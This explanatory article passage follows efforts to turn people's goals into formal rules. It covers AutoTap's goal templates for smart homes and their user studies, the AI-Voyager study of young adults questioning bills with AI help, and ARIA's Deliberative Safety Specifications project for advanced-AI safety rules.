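Many smart homes run on instructions such as "IF it begins to rain, THEN close the window." That instruction doesn't keep the window closed, because someone can open it after the rain starts. With AutoTap, the user instead states the goal that the window should never be open while it's raining, and the software works out the instructions.

To design the sentence templates, Zhang and colleagues asked 71 owners of smart devices to write ten statements each about what their devices should always or never do. Seven templates covered about 99 percent of the statements. This partly eases a doubt about Dwyer's catalog of patterns, which drew on specifications that specialists had chosen to write. But about a quarter of the owners had a degree or job in computer science or technology, and asking for "always" and "never" statements made all of them more likely to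 write sentences that fit a template.

A resident could use one of the templates to say that the robot should never be in the elevator while a resident is in it:

□¬(robot_in_elevator ∧ resident_in_elevator)

AutoTap would model the states that the system can reach and find the events that lead from an allowed state to a forbidden one. It would then add an instruction for each event:

- IF the robot enters the elevator WHILE a resident is in it, THEN the robot leaves.
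- IF a resident enters the elevator WHILE the robot is in it, THEN the robot leaves.

The software tries to preserve all behavior that already complies, so it doesn't simply ban the robot from the elevator. It also doesn't try to make the resident leave, because it can't control her.

Both instructions take effect only after the forbidden event has happened. AutoTap allows a violation if an instruction corrects it immediately, and it assumes that devices respond at once. A window that opens for a second in the rain does little damage, but a heavy robot that enters an occupied elevator may hit someone before the correction takes effect.

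### What AutoTap's users got right

Zhang and colleagues then recruited 78 people online and gave them seven tasks each. Some participants wrote ordinary "IF … THEN" instructions, while others stated goals with AutoTap's templates. On each of the study's 14 tasks, a larger share of people got the answer right with the templates, although the difference was statistically significant for only five tasks.

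The templates helped most when a goal required several instructions. In one task, a robot vacuum kept catching on a drawstring that lay on the floor when the curtains were open. More than 55 percent of people using the templates solved it, but fewer than 5 percent of those writing instructions did, and they usually forgot one of the two they needed. On another task, which required either two goals or six instructions, everyone missed some cases.

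The researchers collected 158 correct sets of goals from participants, and AutoTap generated working instructions for 157 of them. It failed on the one that required closing and locking an oven door at the same moment, because it could add only one action at a time. These figures leave out everyone who stated the wrong goal. A common mistake in the vacuum task was to say that open curtains and a running vacuum should "always occur together." Given that goal, AutoTap would start the vacuum whenever someone opened the curtains.

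That mistake would be easy to spot in the finished instructions, but participants never saw them. AutoTap can detect contradictory goals, such as always keeping a window open and never opening it while the air conditioner is on, but it can't detect a consistent goal that the user didn't mean.

Letting people try the instructions out might help, though it takes time. In an experiment by Littman, Ur and Lu, 30 people spent a total of 84 hours, nearly three hours each, debugging instructions in a simulated smart home. McCall, Zeng and colleagues point out in *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming* that researchers have built tools to find faulty instructions but have done little to study how usable those tools are.

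### Reading a bill and proposing changes

AI-Voyager is a website where users start from rules that somebody else has drafted. It holds 3,653 versions of laws, bills and policies. Users can read a document, ask an AI about it, open the passage behind each answer, edit the text and publish a proposed revision. Gaikwad and colleagues tested the reading and questioning but not the editing or publishing, so there is no evidence yet on whether laypeople can use it to turn an objection into better wording.

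The participants were 24 unpaid adults aged 18 to 24, six of whom took part in pilot sessions. They studied two bills, a New York law on automated hiring tools in public agencies and a North Carolina proposal on chatbots that handle health information. They read each one for three minutes without AI and explored it with the AI for nine. The researchers then hid the AI and asked them to explain the bill aloud and say what they would change. For one bill, participants could also ask the AI to answer from a particular perspective, such as a policymaker's or a philosopher's.

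Most suggestions concerned how the bills would work, and few were ideological. One person asked what the hiring law meant by AI: "Is that machine learning? Is that ChatGPT?" Another saw nothing in it to ensure compliance. A third noticed that the chatbot bill required companies to keep certain data for at least 60 days but didn't specify what should happen after that.

These are the kinds of gaps that someone has to close before formalizing a rule, and people found them in under 15 minutes per bill. But the person who asked about the 60 days was following up on a question the AI had suggested. In the study, no legal experts judged whether the gaps were real, and the suggestions didn't go to any legislature.

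Participants rarely opened the passages the AI cited, although several said citations made them trust it more. One described citations as a way to cross-check the answers, then admitted, "I have not checked the sources here." Gaikwad and colleagues suggest displaying the passage next to each claim and asking readers to confirm an important provision before they draft a change. For the medicine rule, a home could similarly put an example of a permitted delivery beside each explanation, so residents don't have to look for it.

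Most participants preferred having the perspectives, which helped them cover more issues in the time available. Some thought more independently without them, and one worried that ready-made viewpoints could "restrict thinking."

### The Deliberative Safety Specifications project

Deliberative Safety Specifications, one of the six social-science projects that ARIA funds, is meant to connect public deliberation directly to formal rules. The AI & Democracy Foundation's *Adoption* page describes it in one sentence, as work to design deliberative processes for defining formal safety specifications for advanced AI and to coordinate putting them into practice. As of December 2026, the project appears to have published neither a specification nor an account of a deliberation that produced one.

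According to the AI & Democracy Foundation's *About* page, its team has designed or led more than 30 intensive deliberative processes for governments and public utilities. The foundation is developing a framework, set out in *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024), that defines milestones for making decisions about AI more democratic. The framework can help an organization judge how much power it gives the public, but it doesn't explain how to write rules that a computer can check.

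The foundation is also exploring "case law" for AI, an approach to public input inspired by how courts work. Residents might find it easier to rule on a late painkiller or a blocked hallway than to debate a formula. Someone would still have to turn their rulings into a rule that a verifier could use, then ask the residents whether it was the rule they meant.
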